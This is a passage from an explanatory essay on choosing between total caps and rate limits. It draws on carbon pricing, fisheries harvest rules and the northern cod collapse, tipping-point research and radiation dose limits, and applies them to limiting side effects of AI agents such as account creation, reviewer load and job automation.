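A cap on the total doesn't determine how much to allow each year. Newell and Pizer (1998), in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, argue that a tax on each tonne of a stock pollutant usually works better than a rigid annual quota. Their argument counts against dividing the cap into equal annual quotas.

Their reason is that one year's emissions barely change the stock. They estimate that the atmosphere held about 34 times as much extra carbon as a year's emissions added. If emissions ran 10% over plan for a year, the stock would be only about 0.3% higher, so the harm from one more tonne hardly depends on how much is emitted that year. The cost of cutting emissions can vary a lot from year to year, for example with the state of the economy. A tax lets firms cut less in years when cutting is expensive and more when it is cheap, while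 under a quota they must meet the same limit whatever the cost.

Newell and Pizer build on a 1974 result by the economist Martin Weitzman. In simplified form, their measure of how much better a tax performs than a quota in a given year is

advantage of the tax = (σ² / 2c²) × (c − bΩ)

Here σ² measures uncertainty about the cost of cutting emissions. The slope c is how steeply the cost of cutting one more tonne rises as firms cut more, and b is how steeply the harm from one more tonne rises with the stock. Ω is a multiplier that increases when the stock fades more slowly or when a change in costs lasts longer. The tax is better if c is greater than bΩ.

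With their figures for climate change, c is far greater. A tax brings more than three times the net benefit of a quota in the first year, and $35 billion more over 40 years. For a quota to do equally well over 40 years, b would have to be 360 times their estimate. Their damage figures date from the 1990s and assume that 3 °C of warming would cost less than 2% of world output. That may well be too low, but a tax would still do better even if b were many times higher.

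The argument depends on harm rising smoothly. Newell and Pizer accept that a nearby dangerous threshold would favour a limit on quantity, and a ceiling that must not be passed is such a threshold. A tax does not guarantee a particular total. If a company charged its teams for every account their agents opened, a team with enough money could still take the stock past the ceiling. The objection to rigid quotas still applies, however. While the stock is far below the ceiling, it matters little whether agents add 80 or 120 permanent items in a given month, provided the total stays capped.

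Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *The role of stocks and shocks concepts in the debate*, reply that the case for a tax depends on how long changes in cost last. In one of their models, total emissions are fixed in advance and must be spread over several periods as cheaply as possible. If cutting emissions is unusually expensive in the current period only, it is cheaper to emit more now and less later. With ten periods left, this period's emissions should absorb nine-tenths of the shock and the price one-tenth. But if the cost has risen permanently, shifting emissions saves nothing because no cheaper period is coming. The planned quantities should then stay the same and the price should absorb the whole shock, which happens under a fixed quota but not under a fixed tax.

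Their reply is stronger against the popular argument that a tax is better simply because greenhouse gases accumulate. Newell and Pizer had already included lasting cost changes in their calculations and still found the tax better. Even with permanent cost changes, the tax was usually better if the best policy was to cut emissions by less than about 40%. But they let costs and benefits determine total emissions. The model with a fixed total is closer to the problem faced by somebody who has been given a ceiling.

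Parsons and Taschini also show that a cap on the total over the whole period handles both kinds of shock if it allows banking (saving unused allowances for later) and borrowing (using later allowances early). Suppose a company allows its agents 1,000 permanent accounts over ten months. A rigid quota of 100 a month would block half the work in a launch month that needs 200 accounts, even though the company could still stay within its total. With borrowing, the agents can open 200 that month and about 89 in each of the other nine. If demand has doubled for good, borrowing doesn't help, and the company should stay at 100 a month and keep the accounts for the most valuable work.

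Banking is unsafe for an effect that fades, because each unit left unused frees less than one unit of room. Suppose agents have been adding 100 units a month for years at δ = 0.1, so the level is close to the ceiling of 1,000. If they then add nothing for five months, the level falls to about 607. A banking rule would credit them with 500 units, but only about 393 units of room have been freed, so using the full credit at once would take the level to about 1,107.

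## Choosing a limit for things that regrow

A population of fish replaces what people take from it, and how fast it does so depends on how many fish are left. The simplest formula for this is called logistic growth:

growth per year = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the population, K is the largest population its surroundings can support, and r is the growth rate of a small population with plenty of room. The population adds few fish a year when it is very small, because few fish are breeding, and when it is close to K, because food is scarce. The table uses r = 0.4 a year and K = 1,000.

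| Population | 100 | 200 | 342 | 500 | 658 | 800 | 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in a year | 36 | 64 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 64 | 36 |

Growth peaks at 100 a year, when the population is half of K. So 100 is the largest catch boats can take every year indefinitely, which fisheries scientists call the maximum sustainable yield.

### When a modest catch is too much

Suppose managers allow a catch of 90 a year, a tenth below the maximum. Growth matches this catch at two population levels, about 658 and about 342. Any population above 342 moves towards 658 and stays there. Below 342, the population grows by less than 90 a year, so each catch leaves fewer fish to breed and the shortfall widens until the population dies out. This catch is therefore sustainable if the population starts at 350, but not if it starts at 330.

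A population of 330 declines slowly at first, to about 295 after ten years, and then falls to zero over the next eleven. The early decline is about 1% a year, which ordinary variation between good and bad years could easily hide.

Reducing the catch lowers the danger point but does not remove it. At 50 a year, it is still about 146. No constant catch is safe from every starting population, whereas for an effect that fades steadily, a single sustainable rate is safe from any starting level below the ceiling. If managers overestimate growth and allow 110 a year, even a full population of 1,000 disappears in about 40 years, 18 of which it spends falling from 600 to 400.

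If boats instead take 15% of the population each year, the population settles at 625 and the catch at about 94, slightly more than the constant catch of 90. The population also recovers from any starting point above zero, because a small population grows by nearly 40% a year and loses only 15% to the boats. From 330, it returns to 600 in about 12 years. It dies out only if boats take 40% or more each year.

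### Three rules for the catch

A third option is to set a minimum population and take only what exceeds it. Fisheries scientists call this constant escapement, because the same number of fish escape the nets each year. The table compares it with the other two rules.

| Rule | Population settles at | Catch a year | If disease cuts the population to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take 90 a year | 658 | 90 | The population is gone in about 12 years |
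| Take 15% a year | 625 | 94 | The catch drops to 45 a year at first, and the population is back at 600 in about 13 years |
| Take everything above 500 | 500 | 100 | Fishing stops for about two years, then returns to 100 a year |

Reed (1979), in *Optimal escapement levels in stochastic and deterministic harvesting models*, showed that under certain conditions a fixed minimum population earns the most money on average, even when growth varies at random. Leaving a fish in the sea is an investment whose return is young fish. Each extra fish adds less to growth as the population rises, so leaving more is worthwhile only until that return falls to what the money from selling them would earn elsewhere. That point comes at the same population every year, whether the year began with many fish or few.

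The result depends on several assumptions. The price of a fish must not depend on how many the boats land, and the cost of catching it can depend only on how many are in the sea. One year's chance variation must not affect the next year's. Managers must know the population exactly before they set the catch, and closing the fishery for a year must cost nothing beyond the lost sales. Few fisheries meet the last two conditions, because surveys give only estimates and a closure puts people out of work.

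The most profitable minimum may also be unsafe. In the example, it is about 438 if fishing costs nothing and interest is 5% a year. If interest were above 40%, faster than the fish can ever multiply, it would be zero, because an owner would earn more by selling every fish and investing the money. The level that must remain is a separate decision and should take priority if it is higher.

### Harvest control rules

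Under a harvest control rule, managers agree in advance what fraction of a population may be harvested at each population size. The fraction typically stays constant while the population is healthy, shrinks as the population falls, and reaches zero at a minimum population size. That minimum is a stock limit, and the permitted fraction is a rate limit that tightens as the population approaches the minimum.

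Canada has thresholds that would suit such a rule. For northern cod, which live off eastern Newfoundland and Labrador, the "Healthy Zone" begins at 80% of the population that produces the maximum sustainable yield, and the "Critical Zone" lies below 40%, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). In the logistic example, these thresholds are 400 and 200. A rule might then allow 15% a year above 400, nothing below 200, and in between

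permitted fraction = 15% × (N − 200) ÷ 200

At a population of 300, this rule allows a catch of 7.5%, or about 22 a year, which is half of what a constant 15% would allow. Counting errors are also less disruptive with the gradual cut than with a fixed minimum of 500, where a count of 490 instead of 510 would close the fishery.

A threshold controls fishing only if a rule ties the catch to it. Fisheries and Oceans Canada has not yet defined a maximum removal rate for northern cod, so the zones classify the population but don't determine how much boats may take.

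In the United States, managers must write a rebuilding plan when a fish population is overfished, meaning too small. The plan usually allows some fishing, at a reduced level. At the end of 2024, NOAA Fisheries had 48 stocks in such plans, ten of which had recovered enough to leave the overfished list. Pacific bluefin tuna reached its target a decade early after several countries cut their catches of young fish. But Ocean Conservancy's *Drifting Off Course* (2026) cites a NOAA analysis in which 65% of stocks in rebuilding plans had flat or falling population estimates. The environmental group adds that many stocks in need of rebuilding are still subject to overfishing.

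The latest national counts show less overfishing but no fewer overfished stocks. NRDC's *The Magnuson-Stevens Act Turns 50* lists 14 stocks of known status as subject to overfishing in 2026, compared with NOAA's 23 at the end of 2024. Ocean Conservancy counts 42 overfished stocks as of 2025, the same as a year earlier, and 52 rebuilt ones. This is roughly as expected, because managers can cut a catch within a season, while a population may need decades to regrow.

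### The collapse of northern cod

For about a century before 1950, boats caught roughly 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year with no obvious decline in the population, according to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992). Then fleets of large trawlers arrived from Europe. The catch reached about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to 139,000 by 1978. The first quotas, set in 1973, were too high to limit the catch. The 1974 quota was 657,000 tonnes, but boats caught only about 372,000.

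Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast in 1977. Its target became a constant fraction of the catchable fish each year, about 16%, which officials converted into a quota in tonnes using scientists' estimate of the population. In 1979, according to Roy's *What went wrong and what can we learn from it?*, the government expected the quota to reach 402,000 tonnes by 1985, but it never exceeded 266,000.

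| Year | Quota (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 135,000 | 138,000 |
| 1984 | 266,000 | 232,000 |
| 1988 | 266,000 | 269,000 |
| 1989 | 235,000 | 253,000 |
| 1990 | 199,000 | 219,000 |
| 1991 | 190,000 | 150,000 |

In January 1989, scientists reported that the fish population was only two-thirds of the size they had estimated in 1987. Keeping to the target fraction would have meant cutting the quota to 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000 tonnes to limit job losses. If the new estimate was right, that quota would take about 30% of the fish. The following year, a review panel urged an immediate cut in fishing, but the minister refused to reduce that year's quota further because of the hardship it would cause.

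A forecast from about 1990 in U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod* showed the cod population growing if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes. Instead, the estimated weight of spawning cod fell from about 400,000 tonnes in 1988 to between 72,000 and 110,000 in 1992. The quota had fallen by only 30% at the start of 1992, so the permitted catch was a growing share of the remaining cod. In practice, Canada's constant-fraction rule worked much more like a constant catch.

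The government cut the quota to 120,000 tonnes in February 1992 and closed the fishery on 2 July, which affected about 19,000 fishermen and fish plant workers. Officials expected inshore fishing to resume in spring 1994, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (1992). The moratorium lasted 32 years, although some small inshore fisheries stayed open in most of those years.

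### Why the count was wrong

One suspected cause of the overestimate is that scientists relied partly on how much fish commercial boats caught for a given effort. Skilled crews with good equipment keep finding the remaining fish, so their catches can stay high while the population shrinks. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for stock assessment from the northern cod collapse*, call overestimation a major risk with this kind of data and recommend independent surveys. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, cautions that the data do not support every supposed lesson of the collapse.

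The catch data contained at least one warning. Between 1982 and 1986, the catch from small inshore boats fell from 113,000 to 72,000 tonnes, while the catch from offshore boats rose from 117,000 to 179,000. The total hardly changed, so anyone looking only at that figure would have missed why inshore crews were already questioning the state of the population.

The catch records were also poor. *Learning from History* (1996), a review of several collapsed stocks by the Fisheries Resource Conservation Council (FRCC) for the Canadian fisheries minister, found that crews had misreported catches and thrown fish back dead. Fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing kills fish, rose during most of the 1980s although quotas were supposed to control it. By the early 1990s it was at least four times the level the council considered reasonable, which means fishing was killing about half the catchable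 cod each year.

How much of the collapse was due to fishing is still disputed. In 1992 the government mainly blamed ecological factors such as very cold water. Fisheries and Oceans Canada now estimates that natural deaths peaked around 1992–94, at a rate that would kill about nine in ten older cod a year even without fishing. However, *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) attributes the decline of the stocks it examines to increased fishing, which intensified as the stocks collapsed. A rigid quota is dangerous under either explanation. When cold water kills more fish or fewer young survive, a previously sustainable catch can push the population below the level from which it recovers.

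Any rule that adjusts the catch to the population depends on the count, but the population can survive some counting errors. In the logistic example, if managers always overestimate the population by 50%, boats meant to take 15% of it actually take 22.5%. The population then settles at about 438, lower than planned but stable. The danger is greater when the error grows as the population falls, or when managers do not act on a lower count.

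Two proposals would limit the fraction of fish caught, even without an accurate count. Walters and Maguire suggest closing large areas to fishing. If 80% of the fish live in closed waters and stay there, boats can take at most 20%, however wrong the estimate is. FRCC recommends permanently reducing the fleet's capacity to catch fish, since capping only days at sea would encourage crews to catch more each day.

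### The fishery now

The commercial fishery reopened in 2024, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates there were 542,000 tonnes of spawning cod at the start of 2026, with a 95% range of 423,000 to 696,000. That puts the population in the Healthy Zone, with a 70% chance that it is above the zone's lower boundary. But scientists have lowered the boundaries over time, and the department warns that this has made the recovery look better than it would from the increase in fish alone. By older estimates, there were 1.6 million tonnes of spawning cod in the early 1960s.

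Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* allows a commercial catch of 59,000 tonnes. Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, expects total removals to rise by about 55% from 2025 and had asked the government to hold them at 42,867 tonnes. At that level, the assessment gives a 36% chance that the population will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026. At 64,301 tonnes, close to the expected new total, the chance is 44%.

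Fishing still takes only a small fraction of the population, so the new quota is far from the overfishing of the 1980s. The counts are less reassuring, because nobody directly measures the recreational catch. Scientists also removed recent tagging data from their model because it conflicted with the surveys and reported catches, and they have not yet explained the conflict.

### The race to fish

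The form of a limit also affects how people behave under it. When a fleet shares one catch limit for the season, each crew has a reason to catch as much as possible before the others use it up. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, in *Slowing the race to fish*, explain that a cap on the total catch can make this race worse. Crews buy bigger boats than they need and take risks in bad weather. They also land their fish all at once, which lowers the price, and regulators find it harder to stop the catch at the limit.

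Individual quotas, or catch shares, divide the total allowed catch in advance so that nobody gains by being first. *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach et al., 2017) compared 39 US fisheries that adopted catch shares with similar fisheries that did not, before and after the change. On average, the fishing season became longer, which is strong evidence that the race slowed. The exceptions included some fisheries that already had rules to spread out the season, and a few where the season became shorter, mostly for lower-value fish in fisheries that catch several species.

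But individual quotas did not save the cod. Canada gave offshore companies their own allocations in the early 1980s, partly to slow the race, but dividing a total does not help if the total is too high. Quotas also gave crews a reason to throw back less valuable fish, a practice FRCC calls high-grading. Because the limit applied to fish landed, not fish killed, the discarded fish died without using up any quota.

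A daily or weekly limit can create a different problem by encouraging people to use all of it. In autumn 2026, regular-season inshore crews in part of the northern cod fishery had a base limit of 10,000 pounds a week (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *2J3KL Northern cod fishery catch limits for fall season inshore fixed-gear harvesters*, 2026). If a crew can't carry unused weight into the next week, it gains nothing by holding back when fish are scarce. Likewise, if a team's agents may open ten accounts a day and unused openings don't carry over, the team has a reason to open ten whether it needs them or not. If ten teams share one allowance of 1,000 accounts, each has a reason to claim accounts early. Giving each team its own allowance for the whole project would remove both incentives, but the allowances would still have to add up to a safe total.

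### AI side effects that may regrow

The fisheries research does not cover AI, so applying it to AI is an inference. The closest match to a fish stock is probably an online community that depends on volunteers. Existing members answer newcomers' questions and teach them how things work, so recruitment depends on how many members remain. Recruitment also slows once most of the people who might be interested have joined. AI agents could drive volunteers away by giving them more work, such as posts to check, or reduce recruitment by answering questions that would otherwise bring people to the site.

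Skill across a whole profession is fairly similar to a resource that regrows from what is left, because skilled people train beginners. If agents do most of the routine work for long enough, there may be too few experienced people left to teach the next group. The analogy is weaker for one person, who can often regain a skill through practice and help from others.

Reviewers' goodwill is harder to judge. Good submissions from agents might restore it after bad ones, but a reviewer who has stopped reading agents' work won't see the improvement. Goodwill also has no natural unit, so a limit would have to use something countable, such as the share of reviewers who still accept agents' work.

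All three mechanisms are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured a growth curve for any of them, so there is no good evidence of where a point of no return might lie. One test would be to compare communities that lost four-fifths of their volunteers with similar ones that lost half. If the first group gains fewer new members each month, recovery probably depends on how many volunteers remain.

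Until somebody has such evidence, tying the permitted rate to the number of people left is safer. Suppose a software project has 40 volunteer reviewers, and agents may submit 80 changes a week, or two per reviewer. If half the reviewers quit, a flat limit of 80 doubles the load on the rest and may drive more of them away. A limit of two per reviewer would fall to 40 a week, and the project could stop accepting agents' changes if fewer than 15 reviewers remained. This rule restricts agents little if the danger turns out to be imaginary, since the limit is still 80 while all 40 reviewers stay.

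Where nobody can measure how much is left, as with skill, a company could reserve a fixed share of each kind of work for people, much as fisheries close some areas to fishing. If agents may do at most 20% of the code reviews, people keep practising on the other 80%, even if the company has badly misjudged how quickly their skills would decline.

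## When to limit both the total and the speed

A cap on the total lets the whole amount arrive at once, which can do harm even if the total is safe. Carbon dioxide is a well-studied case. In *Cumulative carbon emissions, emissions floors and short-term rates of warming*, Bowerman, Frame and colleagues (2011) used a simple climate model to estimate the warming from each of 395 possible paths for future emissions. The peak temperature depended almost entirely on total emissions since 1750, whether they came early or late. The peak rate of warming depended on the highest annual emissions.

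Each extra billion tonnes of carbon a year in peak emissions raised the peak warming rate by about 0.016 °C per decade. Two emissions paths with the same total, but with peaks 5 billion tonnes a year apart, would therefore reach about the same temperature, but the path with the higher peak would have a peak warming rate 0.08 °C per decade higher. Warming reached 0.2 °C per decade when emissions peaked at 11.5 billion tonnes of carbon a year, or about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is roughly what the world emitted in 2025.

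Bowerman and colleagues therefore proposed two targets, one for cumulative emissions up to 2200 and one for the peak emission rate. They suggest that the second target could cover short-lived gases.

A tight cap on the total can also limit the speed. When emissions totalled less than a trillion tonnes of carbon and never fell by more than 4% a year, warming was no faster than 0.2 °C per decade. A small total leaves little room for a high peak unless emissions then fall very quickly. However, the emissions paths studied were smooth, had a single peak and covered only carbon dioxide. Bowerman and colleagues expect that other gases would widen the range of warming speeds.

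### Damage that depends on speed

Fast warming does extra damage because species, farms and infrastructure need time to adjust. *DICE-RD* (Michaelis and Wirths, 2020) collects estimates of the fastest warming that most ecosystems can tolerate, which range from 0.05 to 0.2 °C per decade. According to one study it cites, 30% of affected ecosystems could adapt within a century to warming of 0.3 °C per decade, but only 17% of affected forests could. Building institutions and infrastructure can also take decades. The paper adds damage from the speed of warming to a standard economic model of climate change and finds that policies that ignore this damage can cause substantial losses, although it calls its results rough estimates at best.

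A speed limit may not be enough, even where speed does the damage. In *Dynamics of pollution control when damage is sensitive to the rate*, Tahvonen (1995) analysed pollution whose damage depends on how fast the stock grows. He found that the best long-term policy may allow higher emissions than a short-sighted one. Contrary to what one would expect, giving less weight to the future typically reduced the best level of emissions.

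The equation for steady fading, in which the stock grows at e − δS, may explain why. An extra unit makes the stock grow faster today, then slows its growth by the same total amount as the unit fades. A planner who counts only damage from speed therefore weighs more damage now against less damage later, and a more patient planner gives the later reduction more weight. Such a planner would accept a high stock if it rose slowly enough. If the level also does harm, the level needs its own limit.

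### Rate-induced tipping

A fast change can cause a collapse that a slower change to the same end point would have avoided. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) calls this rate-induced tipping. *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a ball resting in a valley beside a hill. Changing conditions move the whole landscape sideways without changing the valley's depth. The ball stays in the valley if the landscape moves slowly, but if it moves fast, the hilltop passes beneath the ball, which then rolls down the far side.

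Ashwin and colleagues also give a simple model. The state in which the system would settle moves at a constant speed, and the system follows it, closing a constant fraction of the gap per unit of time. The response time is one divided by that fraction. The gap grows until it equals the speed multiplied by the response time, and the system tips if the gap reaches a certain size, its tolerance. So

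highest safe speed = tolerance ÷ response time

This has the same form as the sustainable rate, which is the ceiling divided by the persistence time. The gap, which is the change the system has yet to absorb, is itself a stock, because new change adds to it and adjustment reduces it. A speed limit therefore keeps this second stock below its own ceiling.

A speed limit matters only when the permitted total is more than the system could absorb at once. Suppose AI agents make permanent changes to a company's software, and the engineers can work safely as long as no more than 30 of the changes are unfamiliar to them. If unfamiliarity has a persistence time of two weeks, the agents can make 15 changes a week. But if the agents are limited to 25 changes in total, they don't need a speed limit, because even if they made all 25 in one day, no more than 25 would be unfamiliar.

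The simple formula can overestimate the safe speed. In one of Ashwin and colleagues' examples, the pull back towards the stable state weakens as the gap grows, and the formula gives a safe speed four times the true one. The difference between a safe speed and one that causes collapse can also be small. In a simple model of the Earth's temperature, they changed conditions between the same two points at different speeds. The temperature recovered at a speed setting of 0.18 a year and ran away at 0.19.

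*A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026) points out that checking that a system is stable at each level along the way does not reveal this danger. A company might show that its accounts department works well with agents doing 20%, 50% or 80% of the work, and still not know whether the department could go from 20% to 80% in a month.

Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites several studies in which ecosystems withstood a slow change but shifted abruptly under a fast one. For human systems, Ritchie and colleagues work through a model of a power grid and name the economy as another system that could respond this way. It is uncertain whether an organisation has a sharp tipping point, but a backlog of changes it has not absorbed can do harm without one.

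### Passing a ceiling briefly

A slow response can also protect a system, because a brief spell above a ceiling may end before the system has had time to collapse. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, give a condition for a safe overshoot:

overshoot ÷ margin < 16 × (response time ÷ time above the ceiling)²

The overshoot is how far the level rises above the ceiling at its peak, and the margin is how far below the ceiling the level is afterwards. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000, the level afterwards is 800, and the system takes ten weeks to respond. If the level stays above the ceiling for 80 weeks, an overshoot of up to 50 is safe. If it stays there for 160 weeks, the safe overshoot is 12.5, because doubling the time divides the safe overshoot by four.

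One model of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north assumes that these currents would eventually collapse if warming stayed above 4 °C. In that model, the currents collapsed when warming peaked at about 5 °C and took some 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C, but not when it peaked at 6 °C and settled within 1,150 years. The Amazon rainforest responds much faster, so it could survive only years or decades above its threshold.

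Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, derived the rule only for small overshoots in which conditions change slowly compared with the system and follow a roughly parabolic path. They also showed that random disturbances can tip a system that never passes its threshold.

The rule allows too much time for larger overshoots. Under the rule, doubling the overshoot cuts the safe time by about 29%, but *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the cut can approach 50%. The rule also treats each system as isolated. In *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026) derive a separate condition for cases where one system's collapse pushes another past its threshold.

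The rule would not apply to many side effects of AI. If an effect never fades and nobody can undo it, its level cannot come back down. In other cases, harm occurs as soon as the level passes the ceiling. For example, an agent that buys more than half of a company's voting shares usually gains control immediately, so there is no slow response to rely on.

Even where the rule applies, it doesn't justify planning to pass a ceiling. It is useful for judging how urgent an accidental breach is. Ritchie and colleagues showed in 2023 that reversing a change too quickly can itself cause tipping, so the fastest retreat is not always the safest. For example, a company that has handed all its invoicing to agents and then switches them off overnight may have nobody left who can send an invoice.

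### Radiation limits

Radiation protection limits doses over periods ranging from a year to a career. The limits are in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that adjusts for how harmful each type of radiation is and which parts of the body it reaches. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that workers receive an average of no more than 20 mSv a year over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows workers up to 50 mSv every year. NASA adopted a career limit of 600 mSv for astronauts in 2022.

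| Limit | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| 50 mSv in any year | A worker receiving the whole five-year allowance of 100 mSv at once |
| Average of 20 mSv a year over five years | Repeated years at the annual maximum |
| 600 mSv in a career | A high lifetime risk of cancer |

The annual limits still allow a large total. Over 40 years, a worker could receive 800 mSv under the international recommendation and 2,000 mSv under the US limit. But a career limit alone would not be enough for astronauts, because 600 mSv within a few hours could make them ill during a mission. So NASA also has short-term limits.

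US facilities must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that this principle rests on a model in which even the smallest dose adds some risk of cancer, although at low doses it is hard to tell whether radiation caused a particular cancer. If risk is proportional to dose, spreading the same total dose over more years doesn't reduce the risk. Annual limits then help mainly by preventing large sudden doses and slowing the growth of the total.

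In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA while keeping its dose limits. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reports that facilities would instead have to take stricter precautions as doses approached the limits, much as a harvest control rule tightens when fish become scarce. The NRC's chairman says the change removes ambiguity without lowering the standard, but Pappas warns that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses. The change was still pending in late August, according to *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026).

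### Choosing for an AI side effect

None of this research is about AI agents, so applying it to them is an inference. The total needs a cap if the full effect would do harm even when it arrived slowly enough for everyone to adjust. The speed needs a limit too if the permitted total would do more harm by arriving overnight than by arriving slowly.

| Side effect | Harmful even if slow? | Worse if sudden? | What to limit |
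|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that could swamp a public consultation | Yes | Hardly | Total |
| Requests to a server | No | Yes | Speed |
| Jobs that agents take over | Perhaps | Yes | Speed, and perhaps the total |

Jobs are the hardest of these to judge. Suppose agents could take over the work of all 1,000 invoice clerks in a town, with each year's automation spread evenly over the year. Clerks who lose their jobs find new ones at a steady rate, with a persistence time of one year. The town's job centre can properly help 250 of them at once. These figures are invented. The table applies the formula for steady fading to the number of clerks out of work.

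| Time taken to automate the jobs | Jobs lost per year | Most clerks out of work at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000 | 632 |
| 2 years | 500 | 432 |
| 4 years | 250 | 245 |
| 10 years | 100 | 100 |

All four plans end with the same number of jobs automated, so a cap on the total would allow either all of them or none. A limit of 250 jobs a year keeps the number of people out of work within what the job centre can handle. The ten-year plan would be gentler still, partly because some clerks would retire before agents took over their work, but it would also delay whatever the town gains from automation.

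The limit has to apply to each year rather than to the average, for the same reason that the fastest warming depends on peak emissions. If the plan spreads automation over ten years but employers automate every job in the ninth, 632 clerks will still be out of work at the same time.

The safe speed also depends on how fast people find work, which may change. If other employers in the town automate at the same time and the persistence time doubles to two years, the four-year plan leaves up to 432 clerks out of work. The limit should then fall to about 125 jobs a year. Whoever sets the limit could track how many clerks are still looking for work and slow the automation when that number approaches 250.

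A speed limit alone is enough only if the town can eventually do without invoice clerks. If it needs 100 people who can still do the work by hand when the agents fail, it also needs to cap the total at 900 automated jobs, because the total would otherwise pass 900 in the fourth year. The town would still need the speed limit, because without it employers could automate 900 jobs in the first year and leave about 570 clerks out of work at once.

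## Setting the period, the reset and whose activity counts

Stock limits and rate limits are the two ends of one scale, which a decaying counter can illustrate. The counter rises by one for every unit an agent adds and loses a constant fraction of its value in each period. When it reaches a cap, the agent has to wait until it falls again. The counter's time constant, τ (tau), corresponds to the effect's persistence time.

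If τ is very long, the counter forgets almost nothing, so the cap limits the cumulative total. If τ is very short, only the latest activity counts, so the cap limits the rate. At a constant rate of addition, the counter settles at that rate multiplied by τ, so

permitted steady rate = cap ÷ τ

The effect settles at the same rate multiplied by its persistence time. The level it approaches is therefore

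level = cap × persistence time ÷ τ

Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 units and the effect has a persistence time of ten months. The table shows what happens if the cap is also 1,000 and only τ changes.

| Counter's time constant | Permitted steady rate | Level the effect approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,000 a month | 10,000 |
| 5 months | 200 a month | 2,000 |
| 10 months | 100 a month | 1,000 |
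| 50 months | 20 a month | 200 |
| Never forgets | None once the total reaches 1,000 | Falls towards zero after the agent stops |

With the one-month counter, the level climbs to ten times the ceiling although the agent never breaks the limit. The 50-month counter is safe but allows only a fifth of the sustainable rate.

When τ equals the persistence time, the counter can track the standing level using only a log of additions, as long as it starts from the amount already present. This makes a cap on the standing level practical even where counting the stock is slow or expensive. An occasional real count is still necessary because the counter's accuracy depends on the estimate of how fast the effect fades. Setting τ to the half-life is an easy mistake, and because the half-life is shorter than the persistence time, the level could then rise 44% above the ceiling.

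A counter with a short memory is safe if its cap shrinks in proportion. In the example, a one-month counter needs a cap of 100, which keeps the level under 1,000 if it starts from zero, no matter how the agent times its additions. But the agent can then never add more than 100 units at once, even when the stock is empty. A counter with a longer memory should not get a higher cap. A 50-month counter with a cap of 5,000 would permit the right steady rate, but it would also let the agent add 5,000 units on the first day.

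### Windows and token buckets

Most practical limits use simpler counters. The simplest counts activity over a fixed window, such as a calendar day, then resets to zero. An agent can add up to twice the limit around any reset. If the limit is ten accounts a day, for example, it can open 20 within a few minutes, ten just before midnight and ten just after. Over a year, though, this gains it only one extra day's allowance.

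The doubling matters more when the window is long relative to the persistence time. For the posts with a persistence time of 84 days and a ceiling of 2,000, bunching around midnight under a limit of 24 a day raises the peak by less than 2%. An allowance of 2,000 every 84 days permits about the same average, but an agent could use one allowance on the last day of a window and the next on the following day. The site would then hold about 4,000 posts, twice the ceiling.

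A shared reset date can also make different agents' bursts happen at the same time. If a hundred teams all get new allowances on the first of the month, they may use them that morning. Staggering the teams' reset days would spread the load without changing any team's allowance.

A rolling window has no reset. It counts whatever the agent added in, say, the past 24 hours, so no 24-hour stretch can contain more than the limit. The software has to record when each addition happened, because each one counts in full until it is 24 hours old and then drops out.

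A token bucket allows bursts of a chosen size. The bucket holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens per unit of time until it is full. Every addition uses up a token, and when the bucket is empty the agent has to wait. Starting from a full bucket, the agent can add at most

b + rt

by time t. With 50 tokens and a refill of ten a day, it could open 60 accounts by the end of the first day and 3,700 by the end of a year. The size of the bucket matters most at first, but after a few weeks nearly all of the total comes from the refill.

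For an effect that fades steadily, the worst case is an agent that adds at the refill rate for a long time and then empties a full bucket at once. The bucket is safe if

b + (r × persistence time) ≤ ceiling

If the ceiling is 1,000 and the persistence time is ten months, a bucket of 200 tokens can refill at no more than 80 a month, because the full bucket plus ten months of refills then adds up to 1,000. With no allowance for bursts, the limit would be 100 a month.

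The best counter forgets additions in the same way as the stock loses them.

| Counter | How it forgets | Stock it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative total | Never | Copied files, which never fade |
| Forgetting counter | A constant fraction at a time | Posts that fade steadily |
| Rolling window | Each addition after a fixed time | Accounts that close after 30 days |
| Token bucket | A fixed amount per day | Work waiting for reviewers |
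| Fixed window | Everything at once | A stock that somebody clears on schedule |

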